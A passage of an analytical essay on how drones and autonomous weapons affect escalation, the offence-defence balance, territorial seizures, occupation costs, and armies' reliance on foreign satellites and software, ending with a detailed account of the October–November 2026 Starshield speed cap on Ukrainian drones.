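The main reply to Simmons-Edler and colleagues is that governments retaliate less when they lose a machine than when they lose people, so small clashes between machines may stay small. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed, "We had nobody in the drone," and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

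Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this idea with 28 people with military experience, in seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

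All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Two of the three also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams had been inclined to strike anyway, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that those three were the teams that lost a crew. There were too few games to reliably estimate the size of the effect, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

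The players' discussions help explain this. Those who had lost a drone made jokes, such as proposing to send Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that it would not go to war over a Predator. They still worried about looking weak, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or shows of force. An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off". Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

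Drones may also cause more incidents, because governments are more willing to send them and rivals are more willing to shoot them down. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that studied both possibilities for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. The table gives approximate results for 259 Americans who considered a territorial dispute involving either drones or crewed aircraft. They were recruited online and were not a representative sample.

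| Action | Approval if the aircraft is a drone | Approval if it has a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an aircraft into the disputed territory | 52% | 42% |
| Shooting down a rival's aircraft there | 72% | 45% |
| Shooting down the rival's next aircraft after losing one's own | 23% | 64% |

Treating approval in a survey as the chance that a government acts is inaccurate, but it gives a rough idea of how the effects combine. The chance that a proposed flight leads to a shooting-down would be 0.52 × 0.72, or about 37 percent, for a drone and 19 percent for a crewed aircraft. The chance that it also leads to retaliation would be about 9 percent for a drone and 12 percent for a crewed aircraft. Per proposed flight, drones would be shot down about twice as often but lead to somewhat fewer retaliations. If generals proposed drone flights about 40 percent more often than crewed ones, both would lead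 to the same number of retaliations.

The advantage may also be smaller outside the United States. The 263 Indians in the CNAS survey were much more willing than the Americans to retaliate for a lost drone, and the type of aircraft made no statistically significant difference to their support for retaliation. CNAS suggests that India's long experience of clashes with Pakistan may explain this. In the combined results, people who had served in the military were also more willing than others to retaliate for a lost drone. Lin-Greenberg's players had military experience too, but they had to plan a response and consider what Katunia would do next.

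Restraint may not last if the losses continue. Lin-Greenberg expects states to respond more strongly when repeated attacks start to weaken their forces, which would happen sooner to a state with a small fleet. In a separate war game, he found that people may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expect little retaliation. A state could wear down its rival's fleet through attacks that were each too small to provoke a war, until the rival had to retaliate or leave.

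The reply's main weakness is that all these experiments deal with the loss of a machine. An armed robot can also kill people, and the victims' country has the usual reasons to strike back. If a great power's robots attacked a state defended by soldiers, only the great power would find its losses easy to overlook. Restraint should be most likely where both sides use machines and keep them away from people, such as over the open sea. Even there, according to DefenceTalk, the war game described by Wong and colleagues suggested that machines could escalate a crisis by accident because they make decisions so quickly.

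In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, RAND researchers concluded that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly. They expect leaders to keep managing crises, and nuclear deterrence, human oversight and international institutions to provide further restraint. But nuclear deterrence does little to protect a small state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Great powers could begin to divide the world by fighting such states while avoiding war with each other.

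## Taking and holding territory with machines

A great power that attacks a small state has to get past its defences and then keep order in the territory it captures. Machines may be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other. An uninhabited island needs almost no policing, but a city of five million people could fall in a week and then need an army to keep order there for ten years.

### Whether machines favour attackers or defenders

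The offence-defence balance is theorists' term for the relative ease of attacking and defending. It can be expressed as a ratio of spending. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is three to one. New weapons can shift the balance before armies notice. Machine guns and barbed wire had made attacks in Europe much harder by 1914, but most generals learned this only when their offensives failed.

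Autonomy has no single effect on how hard it is to take territory, because armies can add it to almost any weapon. The drone specialist Kallenborn points out in *Swords and Shields* that a land mine is a very simple autonomous weapon that protects ground, while munitions that hunt for radars help an attacker destroy air defences. He writes that defenders may gain more because their weapons don't have to move, and so can be cheaper, and because defenders can alter the battlefield to confuse an attacker's machines.

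Russia's experience in Syria supports him. The Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle it sent there, struggled to spot enemies more than two kilometres away and could not use its sensors or weapons while moving. Parts of its suspension were unreliable, and its remote control had a much shorter range than expected. A gun that stays in one place would have avoided most of these problems.

Supply is the main area where autonomy may favor attackers. They have to carry everything forward, so Kallenborn expects autonomous supply vehicles to help them more than they help defenders, although a convoy without people might respond badly to an ambush. In Ukraine, supply robots have also helped defenders stay in positions that trucks could no longer reach.

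### When both sides have more machines

Cheap robots will probably give both sides more weapons, which can change the balance between offense and defense even if the weapons themselves stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that such growth often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

One model of an invasion divides a front into sectors. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few sectors. Defenders have cover, so the attacker loses more than one machine for each one it destroys. Only a limited number of machines can usefully fight in one sector, because beyond that number they obstruct each other and are easy to hit.

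The table applies the model to a front of ten sectors, each with room for 100 attacking machines. The attacker loses two machines for every defending machine it destroys.

| Machines on each side | Defenders in each sector | Sectors attacked | Attackers that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

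With 200 machines on each side, the defender has 20 in each sector. The attacker sends 100 into each of two sectors, loses 40 in each, and breaks through with the remaining 120. With 500 machines on each side, every sector has 50 defenders, and the 100 attackers that fit into a sector can only cancel them out. A larger attacking army would not help, because the extra machines would have no room to fight. The number of machines a state needs therefore depends on the length of its front, not the size of its enemy's army.

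This favors small, rich states with short borders. South Korea could fill its front with machines far more easily than Kazakhstan. But the model covers only one round of fighting, and a stronger attacker could send new waves until the defender ran out of machines. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to hold over repeated rounds, though they have not studied this in depth.

France built the Maginot Line, a series of fortifications, along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the border with Belgium, partly because of the expense. Germany used this gap in 1940 by attacking through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the war would have gone better for the defenders if both sides had spent twice as much.

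Missile attacks on a single target follow a different pattern. Suppose an attacker launches A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, spread evenly among them. If each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and every missile that gets through hits, the expected number of hits is

A(1 − P)^(D/A)

If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping a missile, then about 50 missiles get through when 100 are fired at 100 interceptors. With 1,000 on each side, about 500 get through, which is much worse for a warship or a power station. Growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker because interceptors cannot form a defence without gaps. Defensive drones might be able to, since they can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it plausible but far from certain that large numbers of drones would eventually favour the defender. Unless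 that happens, a small state could be safe from invasion but still be coerced by bombardment.

### Ukraine's front and the Taiwan Strait

Before 2026, the war in Ukraine seemed to confirm that cheap drones stop advances. Russia, with several hundred thousand troops in the war, took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, even though a dozen Ukrainian infantrymen sometimes held five kilometres of line or more. Based on the model, so few may have been able to hold because drones that see and hit almost everything near the front limit how many attackers can gather in one place. If only 20 attackers could gather in each sector of the example above, ten defenders per sector would be enough to stop them, and the whole front would need 100 defenders instead of 500.

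Drones also make surprise harder. The attacker in the model succeeds because the defender can't tell which sector it will attack, but columns of vehicles moving towards one village are easy to see from the air.

Drones were only part of the reason advances stalled in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023 ran into deep minefields, trenches and artillery when both sides had far fewer small drones than two years later. Drones stopped advances where crews were already in place, but they did little to protect Russia's thinly guarded border in the Kursk region. In August 2024, when drones were already common, Ukrainian troops crossed that border and claimed control of about 1,000 square kilometres within a week. Russia later brought in troops and drone crews and retook nearly all of it.

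American plans for defending Taiwan similarly depend on machines to slow an attacker at sea. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines would hold up the invasion for about a month while other forces arrived.

The Taiwan Strait helps the defenders because it is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and troopships are large, slow and much easier for software to recognise than soldiers in a wood. But drones that can travel that far cost more than the small ones used in Ukraine. China could attack launch sites and warehouses before its ships sailed, and an island under attack would be hard to resupply. China could also blockade Taiwan without landing any troops. The plan is therefore better suited to stopping an invasion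 than a blockade, and no war has yet tested it.

The evidence that robots can make advances possible again is newer and more limited. Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi opened gaps in a front full of drones but retook little ground. The attackers relied on secrecy and on blinding the enemy's drones, which fits the model because it gave them back the advantage of surprise. An army that loses robots instead of people can also keep attacking after many failed attempts. The defender can replace robots too, so this advantage is greatest against an opponent that is short of machines or still relies on soldiers.

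On present evidence, machines make it harder to invade a compact state that has plenty of them, and easier to invade a large state that leaves long stretches of border unguarded. If attackers regain only part of their advantage, everyone could be worse off than if they regained all of it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack. When attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. The states do worst in between, where they need large arsenals to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails.

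### Small, quick seizures

A state can take unguarded land without breaking through a front. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer whole states have declined since the Second World War, but that attempts to take parts of them have remained far more common than earlier research recognised. Attackers before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area, whereas today they more often seize a small area and try to avoid war. Such a seizure is called a fait accompli, and the other side must either accept it or fight to reverse it. Attackers increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison, because the owner is less likely to go to war over them.

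Altman's earlier article, *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counted 112 land grabs of this kind between 1918 and 2016, or slightly more than one a year. Most did not start a war, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). But Altman's 2026 book, which covers 175 conquest attempts from 1918 to 2024, shows that miscalculated seizures caused many of the wars since 1945, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*. When Argentina's government seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, they had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines, and it did not expect Britain to send a fleet 13,000 kilometres to take them back.

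Uncrewed forces would work best in empty, unguarded places, which have few civilians for software to mistake for soldiers and nobody to govern afterwards. A robot boat could put sensors and guns on a reef overnight, much as one carried an armed robot to the Kinburn Spit in Ukraine. The machines could stay for months without food or shelter, though they would need power and repairs. A government might also be more willing to leave robots than soldiers on an isolated rock.

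Machines may be easier to remove than soldiers. A fait accompli works partly because the state that lost the territory would have to kill people to take it back, which could lead to a larger war. Destroying robots carries less of this risk, and the Americans in the CNAS survey were more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft. A state that wanted to keep territory its robots had taken might therefore have to send some soldiers.

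Cheap machines could also guard places that are empty today. In the mid-1990s, China occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims, and the Philippine government found out only after China had built structures there. A few cameras and patrol drones would now make such a surprise much harder. Machines will probably make small seizures easier to attempt but also easier to detect and reverse, so attempts may increase more than the amount of land that changes hands.

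The motives for these seizures also make them an unlikely route to a divided world. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the wealth of a disputed area, or the ethnic group living there, does little to explain attempts to take it since 1945. Those who seize land often want to be seen doing it, and the attempts often stem from officers' hopes of promotion. Robot boats would give an ambitious officer more chances to impress his superiors. But even if successful seizures tripled from their historical rate of about one a year, they would mostly transfer reefs, hills and strips of border.

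Crimea is a large exception, with an area of about 27,000 square kilometres and more than two million inhabitants. Russia took it in 2014 with few deaths, but relied on soldiers, who surrounded Ukrainian bases, negotiated with the commanders inside and guarded the parliament while local politicians installed a new government. Russia already had a naval base and many local supporters there. Robots could have blocked the roads, but it is hard to see how they would have persuaded Ukrainian officers to change sides.

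### How many people an occupation needs

Occupying armies have usually needed forces in proportion to the population. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) explains that soldiers and police have to protect people where they live and cut off any help they might give to insurgents. A few hundred fighters hiding among five million people can therefore tie down a very large force. Quinlivan compared several operations by the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants.

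| Operation | Security personnel | Population | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission in Cambodia | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Indian campaign in Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | more than 111,000 | 5.5 million | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | about 20 |

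The two highest figures became a benchmark of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, an occupier needs 200,000 people to control a country of 10 million and 800,000 to control one of 40 million. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and some occupations needed far fewer people. After World War II, the constabulary in the American zone of Germany had only 2.2 members per 1,000 Germans, slightly below the ratio of police to residents in the United States in the 1990s. Germany had surrendered, and the constabulary's main tasks were keeping public order and controlling the black market.

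The benchmark became politically important before the invasion of Iraq. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) recounts that Quinlivan published an update calling for 500,000 foreign troops to stabilise 25 million Iraqis. General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told Congress that the task would take several hundred thousand. The United States and its allies sent less than half the number Quinlivan had called for, and a large insurgency followed. More troops might have prevented it, but disbanding the Iraqi army also left many armed men without work.

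Long occupations need even more people because soldiers have to go home. Quinlivan calculated that if a third of an army is abroad on six-month tours, each unit gets only a year at home between tours. At this rate, an occupier would need 600,000 soldiers in total to keep 200,000 in place. Robots do not need home leave, but they need time for charging and repair.

By this benchmark, occupying most of the world directly with soldiers alone looks impossible. Controlling four billion people at 20 security personnel per 1,000 would take 80 million personnel, several times as many as now serve in all the world's armed forces. Even the low German ratio would require almost nine million.

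Machines could more plausibly replace occupying troops if the force needed depends on the number of insurgents rather than the size of the population. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War and found that outcomes closely followed the number of troops per insurgent. Forces with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. By this measure, an occupier facing 5,000 insurgents in a country of 10 million would need about 50,000 troops, a quarter of the number given by the population benchmark.

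Machines that find and kill insurgents directly reduce the number of troops an occupier needs if success depends on the ratio of troops to insurgents. If it depends on the ratio of troops to inhabitants, machines have to protect and watch ordinary people every day, which is much harder. The ratio of troops to insurgents is also difficult to use for planning, because the number of insurgents depends on how the occupier behaves. An army that kills 5,000 insurgents and many of their neighbours may soon face more insurgents than it started with.

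Harsh rule does not reliably reduce the number of troops an occupier needs. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* found that forces fighting insurgents abroad needed more troops per inhabitant when they relied on coercion than when they tried to win people's support. An occupation by robots would probably rely heavily on coercion, since machines are poor at winning support. The machines would then have to replace a larger force than a milder occupier would need.

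### Which of the occupier's jobs machines can do

Surveillance is the part of holding territory that machines do best. One drone can watch several streets, and software can search recordings for a car or a face. But watching people does not reveal what they intend. American forces in Afghanistan flew dozens of tethered balloons with powerful cameras over bases and towns, and the Taliban still won.

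Fixed borders also suit machines. Gartzke notes that Israel has used remotely controlled combat systems to patrol its borders. Around Gaza it built a fence with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns. The system saved soldiers for years, but Hamas studied it and attacked many of its parts at once on 7 October 2023. Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the guns and observation towers, then broke through the fence in dozens of places. Israel had too few soldiers nearby to stop the attackers quickly, partly because commanders had trusted the fence.

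At checkpoints, machines can check identities but have not replaced the guards. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Israeli forces in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, used a facial-recognition system called Red Wolf to tell soldiers whether to let a Palestinian through. Israel had also installed a remotely operated turret there that could fire stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Soldiers still staffed the checkpoints and a person controlled the turret, so the machines mainly complemented the soldiers by giving them more information and control.

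Patrols in towns are harder to automate than they look. In September 2023 New York's police department began testing a wheeled security robot, the K5, in the Times Square subway station. It could not climb stairs, police officers accompanied it, and the city withdrew it within months. Walking and flying robots can manage stairs, but people under occupation would throw paint at their cameras and steal their batteries. A patrol is useful partly because soldiers can calm an argument, search a cellar or notice that the children have disappeared from a street.

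Arrests may be the hardest task for a machine, which has to recognise the right person, follow him indoors and restrain him without killing him or anyone else. Killing is much easier. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman they could not safely approach by sending in a remotely operated robot carrying explosives. An occupier that can kill suspects but not arrest them loses the information prisoners might give, and kills many people whose guilt is doubtful. It would still need people to search houses, even if robots went in first.

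Administration may be easier to automate than street work. Software can already translate documents, collect taxes and issue permits, so a small staff could run offices that once needed thousands of clerks. But it can also spread mistakes quickly. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's automated welfare scheme, Robodebt, wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people. Australians could complain to courts and journalists, but people under occupation might have no such protection and might support insurgents instead. Someone would still have to repair the water supply and settle land disputes.

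Informants are valuable because they know things that people keep away from cameras and phones. Software that reads messages can replace some informants until people change how they communicate. China's Xinjiang region, where the government has repressed the Uyghur population, offers the best large-scale evidence on whether surveillance can replace people, although it is not a foreign occupation. The authorities there combined cameras, phone searches and a data system that flagged people as suspicious. They also advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in about a year and sent officials to stay in families' homes. Surveillance created work for police instead of replacing them, because it produced more names to investigate.

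Machines might greatly reduce the number of people needed to occupy a country, but the occupier would still need many. As a rough example, suppose a country of 10 million needs 200,000 security personnel, and half of them watch, guard, patrol or staff checkpoints. If machines let 20,000 operators and mechanics do the work of those 100,000, the occupier would still need 120,000 people, or 12 per 1,000 inhabitants. Even if the machines needed no staff, the occupier would need the remaining 100,000 for arrests, informants, administration and other work.

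Not all of these people have to come from the occupying country. Almost two thirds of the full-time security personnel in Malaya were police or special constables, and Britain and the Commonwealth sent only about 40,000 regular troops. A modern occupier could combine robots with local police. It would then depend on local people to obey it, although machines might help it watch them.

### Whether conquest would pay

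Gartzke makes two claims about territory that seem to conflict. He thinks cheap patrolling robots may revive occupation and reverse the long decline of wars over territory, and he suggests that states might "dial in" an occupation from afar. But he also expects land to matter less once military power comes from factories.

The two claims are compatible because one concerns the cost of holding land and the other concerns part of its value. Suppose a province's people give its conqueror military strength worth 6 a year and its minerals are worth 5, but the province costs 12 to hold. The conqueror loses 1 a year. If robots cut the cost to 6 and the military value of the people to 3, the conqueror gains 2 a year, even though the province's value has fallen from 11 to 8. If the military value falls to 3 but the cost falls only to 9, the conqueror still loses 1 a year.

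Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1998) studies the occupation of industrial societies, including Western Europe under Nazi Germany and Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union, and finds that a ruthless occupier can profit. Factories and railways are easy to control, most people depend on wages and food that the occupier can withhold, and repression makes resistance hard to organise. During the Second World War, France made enormous payments to Germany while French police and officials did much of the work of keeping order.

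This finding changes what Gartzke's second claim implies. If military power comes from factories, industrial territory becomes more valuable, even as farmland and population matter less. Liberman's cases suggest that the winner of a robot war could often gain more by capturing the loser's factories than by destroying them. To run them, the conqueror would have to be brutal enough to make people work or own machines that could do their jobs.

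But occupied factories have not always produced what the occupier wanted. In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, to enforce reparations. German workers and officials refused to cooperate, and coal deliveries collapsed for months. France used less violence than Germany did in the 1940s, so the case fits Liberman's emphasis on ruthlessness. It also shows that an occupier can depend heavily on people who know how to run a mine.

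An occupier that seized an automated factory would have less to fear from strikes, but the former owner could delete the factory's software and foreign suppliers could withhold spare parts. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The most valuable factories may therefore be the easiest to ruin before an invader can use them.

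Whether an occupation is profitable can depend on the cost of security. Suppose the country of 10 million people produces $100 billion a year and the occupier takes a tenth of it, or $10 billion. At $50,000 a year for each member of the security forces, 200,000 people also cost $10 billion, so the occupier gains nothing. Now suppose robots replace 80,000 of those people, with two robots for each person to allow for charging and repair. The remaining 120,000 people cost $6 billion a year. The 160,000 robots, at $30,000 each and with a life of two years, cost $2.4 billion a year, which leaves a profit of $1.6 billion.

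That profit would turn into a loss of $5.6 billion if insurgents destroyed the average robot after six months, because the robots would then cost $9.6 billion a year. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the invasion, sanctions and lost trade. The occupier would have less to take from a poorer country, and a richer country could probably afford more machines to defend itself.

Places with valuable resources and few inhabitants look like much more attractive targets. Holding a mine, a port or an island beside a shipping lane requires far fewer arrests and informants than holding a city. Machines are worst at making arrests and recruiting informants, so automation would reduce the cost of holding such places by a larger share than it would for a city. If machines revive conquest, it will probably begin there. Most of the world's people live in places that would still be expensive to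 occupy, so a power that wanted to control them would have good reason to look for ways to do it without an occupying army.

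## Armies that depend on another country's networks and software

A great power can limit another state's army without invading if that army needs the great power's satellites, software or spare parts to fight. In October 2026 Ukraine's fastest drones began losing their satellite connection in flight. Ukraine owned and flew the drones, but people in another country controlled how fast they could go.

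### What a supplier can withhold

Satellite links are the quickest to cut. A drone beyond the range of its operator's radio needs a satellite to carry commands to it and video back. The supplier can change a setting to disconnect every terminal, or only those on certain accounts, in a certain area or moving above a certain speed. The operators notice at once, but they cannot tell from the lost connection alone whether the cause is an order to disconnect them, a fault or enemy jamming.

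GPS is harder to withhold than a satellite link. The US military runs it but cannot simply exclude one country, because anyone can receive the ordinary signal. The military could jam that signal across a region, but this would also disrupt ships, aircraft and phones there. Allies that use the encrypted military signal, which resists jamming better, need keys from the United States, which could stop renewing them. Many receivers can also use Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou or Russia's GLONASS, so an army can prepare more easily for losing GPS than for losing a satellite link.

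A supplier can also withhold data. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence that Ukraine could use to strike Russian forces but kept sharing defensive intelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *US officials say offensive aid to Ukraine cut, but defensive one continues*. It also blocked Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images from Maxar. Soldiers said that battle software built around those images had become unusable, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing* (2025). Starlink kept working during the suspension, which the United States lifted within days, when Kyiv accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

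A supplier's control over an AI model depends on where the model runs. A company can withdraw a model in its own data centre within minutes. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after newspapers reported that the unit was using its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A model stored on a drone keeps working if the supplier stops updating it, but gradually becomes less accurate as the enemy changes its vehicles and decoys. Outsiders may never notice the decline. Foreign owners of the American F-35 fighter also depend on regularly updated files, which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied in 2025 that the aircraft has a kill switch, but an F-35 with old files would be easier to shoot down.

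The chips and batteries an army already has keep working after an embargo begins, so the embargo only stops it from building new machines or repairing old ones. An army that loses 10,000 drones a month and has parts for another 30,000 can continue as before for three months. Embargoes are also hard to hide. When China imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, the company had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

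A lack of spare parts takes longest to disable an army, especially one with durable machines. The United States cut off parts for Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, yet Iran kept some of them flying for decades by stripping others for parts, smuggling parts in and making its own. Expendable drones need few spare parts but must be replaced constantly, so an army that relies on them would feel an embargo on components much sooner than Iran did.

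### The speed cap of October 2026

Starshield is the military version of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's Starshield accounts use the ordinary Starlink satellites but exempt military drones from the commercial service's low speed limit. SpaceX introduced this limit in February 2026 to stop Russian forces from putting Starlink terminals on attack drones. Terminals in Ukraine restarted if they moved faster than 90 km/h for two minutes, and only approved ones could connect (TechRadar, *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit*, 2026), so Russia lost its access.

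On the night of 13–14 October, the military accounts also began to fail when drones flew faster than about 160 km/h (100 mph). Serhii Beskrestnov, the communications specialist who made the cap public, said Ukraine's forces had received no warning, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Some units lost their connections at speeds as low as 72 km/h, but the threshold rose to 160 km/h on 15 October, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). President Trump said on 22 October that the problem was solved. Ukrainian officials disagreed the next day, and on 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry reported that both services worked above 400 km/h again, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

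Drone units ran into the same cap again from 10 November, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine, Russia, US resume trilateral peace talks in Abu Dhabi* reports that the three countries' delegations resumed talks there the same day, after a nine-month pause. Territory was the main dispute. President Zelensky announced the renewed restrictions on 12 November and complained that somebody in America was treating Ukrainian territory as if it were not Ukrainian, according to The Straits Times' *Putin lets Europe join Ukraine peace talks*. Nobody has shown that the cap was connected to the talks, though the timing is suggestive.

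By late November the service was back to normal over land that Kyiv controls, but the cap remained over Russian-occupied land. Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026) reports that on 2 December the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said Starlink was working normally and Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts were unfinished. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said the same day that speed limits were still in force, according to UA.News' *Sybiga poinformował o ograniczeniu prędkości sieci Starlink na Ukrainie*.

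Rubio's account is hard to reconcile with earlier reports. Ukraine's access to Starshield became known in December 2024, and according to a journalist's sources cited by Militarnyi, Germany pays for the service under a contract that runs to April 2027. Militarnyi's *Starshield Contract Expires in 2027* (2026) reports that Ukraine's agreement with the US government ends in mid-2027 and that Kyiv wants to extend it. Rubio may have meant a different contract.

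### What the cap did to Ukraine's drones

The cap most hampered strike drones that attack supply lines 50 to 200 kilometres away and interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered Shahed attack drones. It also applied to helicopters that hunt drones, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Mediafax's *Ucraina negociază cu SUA eliminarea restricțiilor Starshield*.

An interceptor flying at 450 km/h can chase a jet-powered Shahed flying at 400 km/h. At 160 km/h, it can only hit one that passes close by. Zelensky complained that even when the cap applied only over occupied land, interceptors had to wait until the Shaheds reached Ukrainian-held territory, which was often too late, according to Voice of America's *Рубіо* (2026).

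The strike drones normally fly at about twice the cap, so flying at the cap roughly doubles their time within reach of Russian air defences. If 70 percent would survive the faster flight and the risk per minute stayed the same, 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7) would survive the slower one, and Ukraine would need about 43 percent more drones to get the same number through. Losses could be higher, since slow drones are also easier to hit.

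The Starlink speed cap did not affect most short-range FPV drones, because their pilots control them by radio or fibre-optic cable. Stationary terminals also kept working, so troops could still talk to each other. Long-range strikes on Russian refineries do not rely on Starlink, which doesn't work over Russia. Ground robots sometimes use Starlink, but they travel at 15 km/h, far below the cap, and the losses Ukrainian units described were of aircraft. Some pilots told the Wall Street Journal that connections occasionally failed at low speeds too.

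Nobody has published a count of the drones lost because of the cap. The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* cites two military sources who described extremely high losses on some missions and the cancellation of others. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Axios that the restrictions made 10 percent of missions fail on the first day in November, 50 percent on the second and 100 percent on the third. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Says 100% of Missions Are Failing Under Starshield Restrictions* interprets this as referring to missions that depended on the affected service. The failure rate cannot have stayed at 100 percent, because a Ukrainian team later disabled a Russian armoured vehicle by flying its drones slowly. One pilot described the effect as a gradual loss of efficiency, with more drones and more work needed for the same result.

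The effect on air defence is also uncertain. In September Ukraine's air force said more than 90 percent of its attempts to intercept propeller-driven drones succeeded, compared with only about 60 percent for jet-powered ones. Zelensky blamed the cap for hits by jet-powered drones and said it had left 2,000 interceptors of one type idle. Measuring the cap's effect would require success rates from the weeks it was in force, which Ukraine has reason to keep secret.

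The loss of strike missions might matter most over a longer period. Ukrainian sources told the journalist Stefan Korshak that the summer's strikes had cut Russian fuel deliveries by road by 60 percent. The Institute for the Study of War credits such strikes with helping to make Ukrainian advances possible, and warned that further disruption could prevent successes like Operation Vivaldi, according to UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations*.

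### Who ordered it

The people who might have ordered the cap all deny it or point to someone else. The table gives their public statements, mainly as reported by TechRadar and in Republic World's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine's Military Starlink Network Slowdown*.

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | It imposed no restrictions, and a technical issue caused the trouble |
| Elon Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, decides any limits on Starshield |
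| President Trump | He did not order it and doubted that Musk had |
| Pete Hegseth, US defence secretary | The Pentagon gave no such order, and Starlink can enforce its terms of service |
| Marco Rubio | Nobody at the White House ordered a slowdown, and Starlink is Musk's business |
| President Zelensky | The restrictions were deliberate |

Two American officials and a Western one, all anonymous, told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders received a message to slow the service, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. A senior official replied that the president had made no such request, which does not rule out one from his staff. The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources said instead that Musk gave the order himself, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Korea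 Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports* (2026). The Journal's sources disagreed about whether Musk had discussed it with Trump beforehand, according to UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026).

The evidence that somebody imposed a cap is much stronger than the evidence about who did. Many units reported the same threshold, it disappeared and came back, and it later applied only on one side of the front line. A software fault would be unlikely to affect only one side. In late October, Musk also undermined his company's explanation by indicating that the restrictions were due to fear that Russia would shoot down SpaceX's satellites, according to Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026). The Pentagon declined to investigate. On 1 December a senior NATO official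 still could not say who was making the decisions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026).

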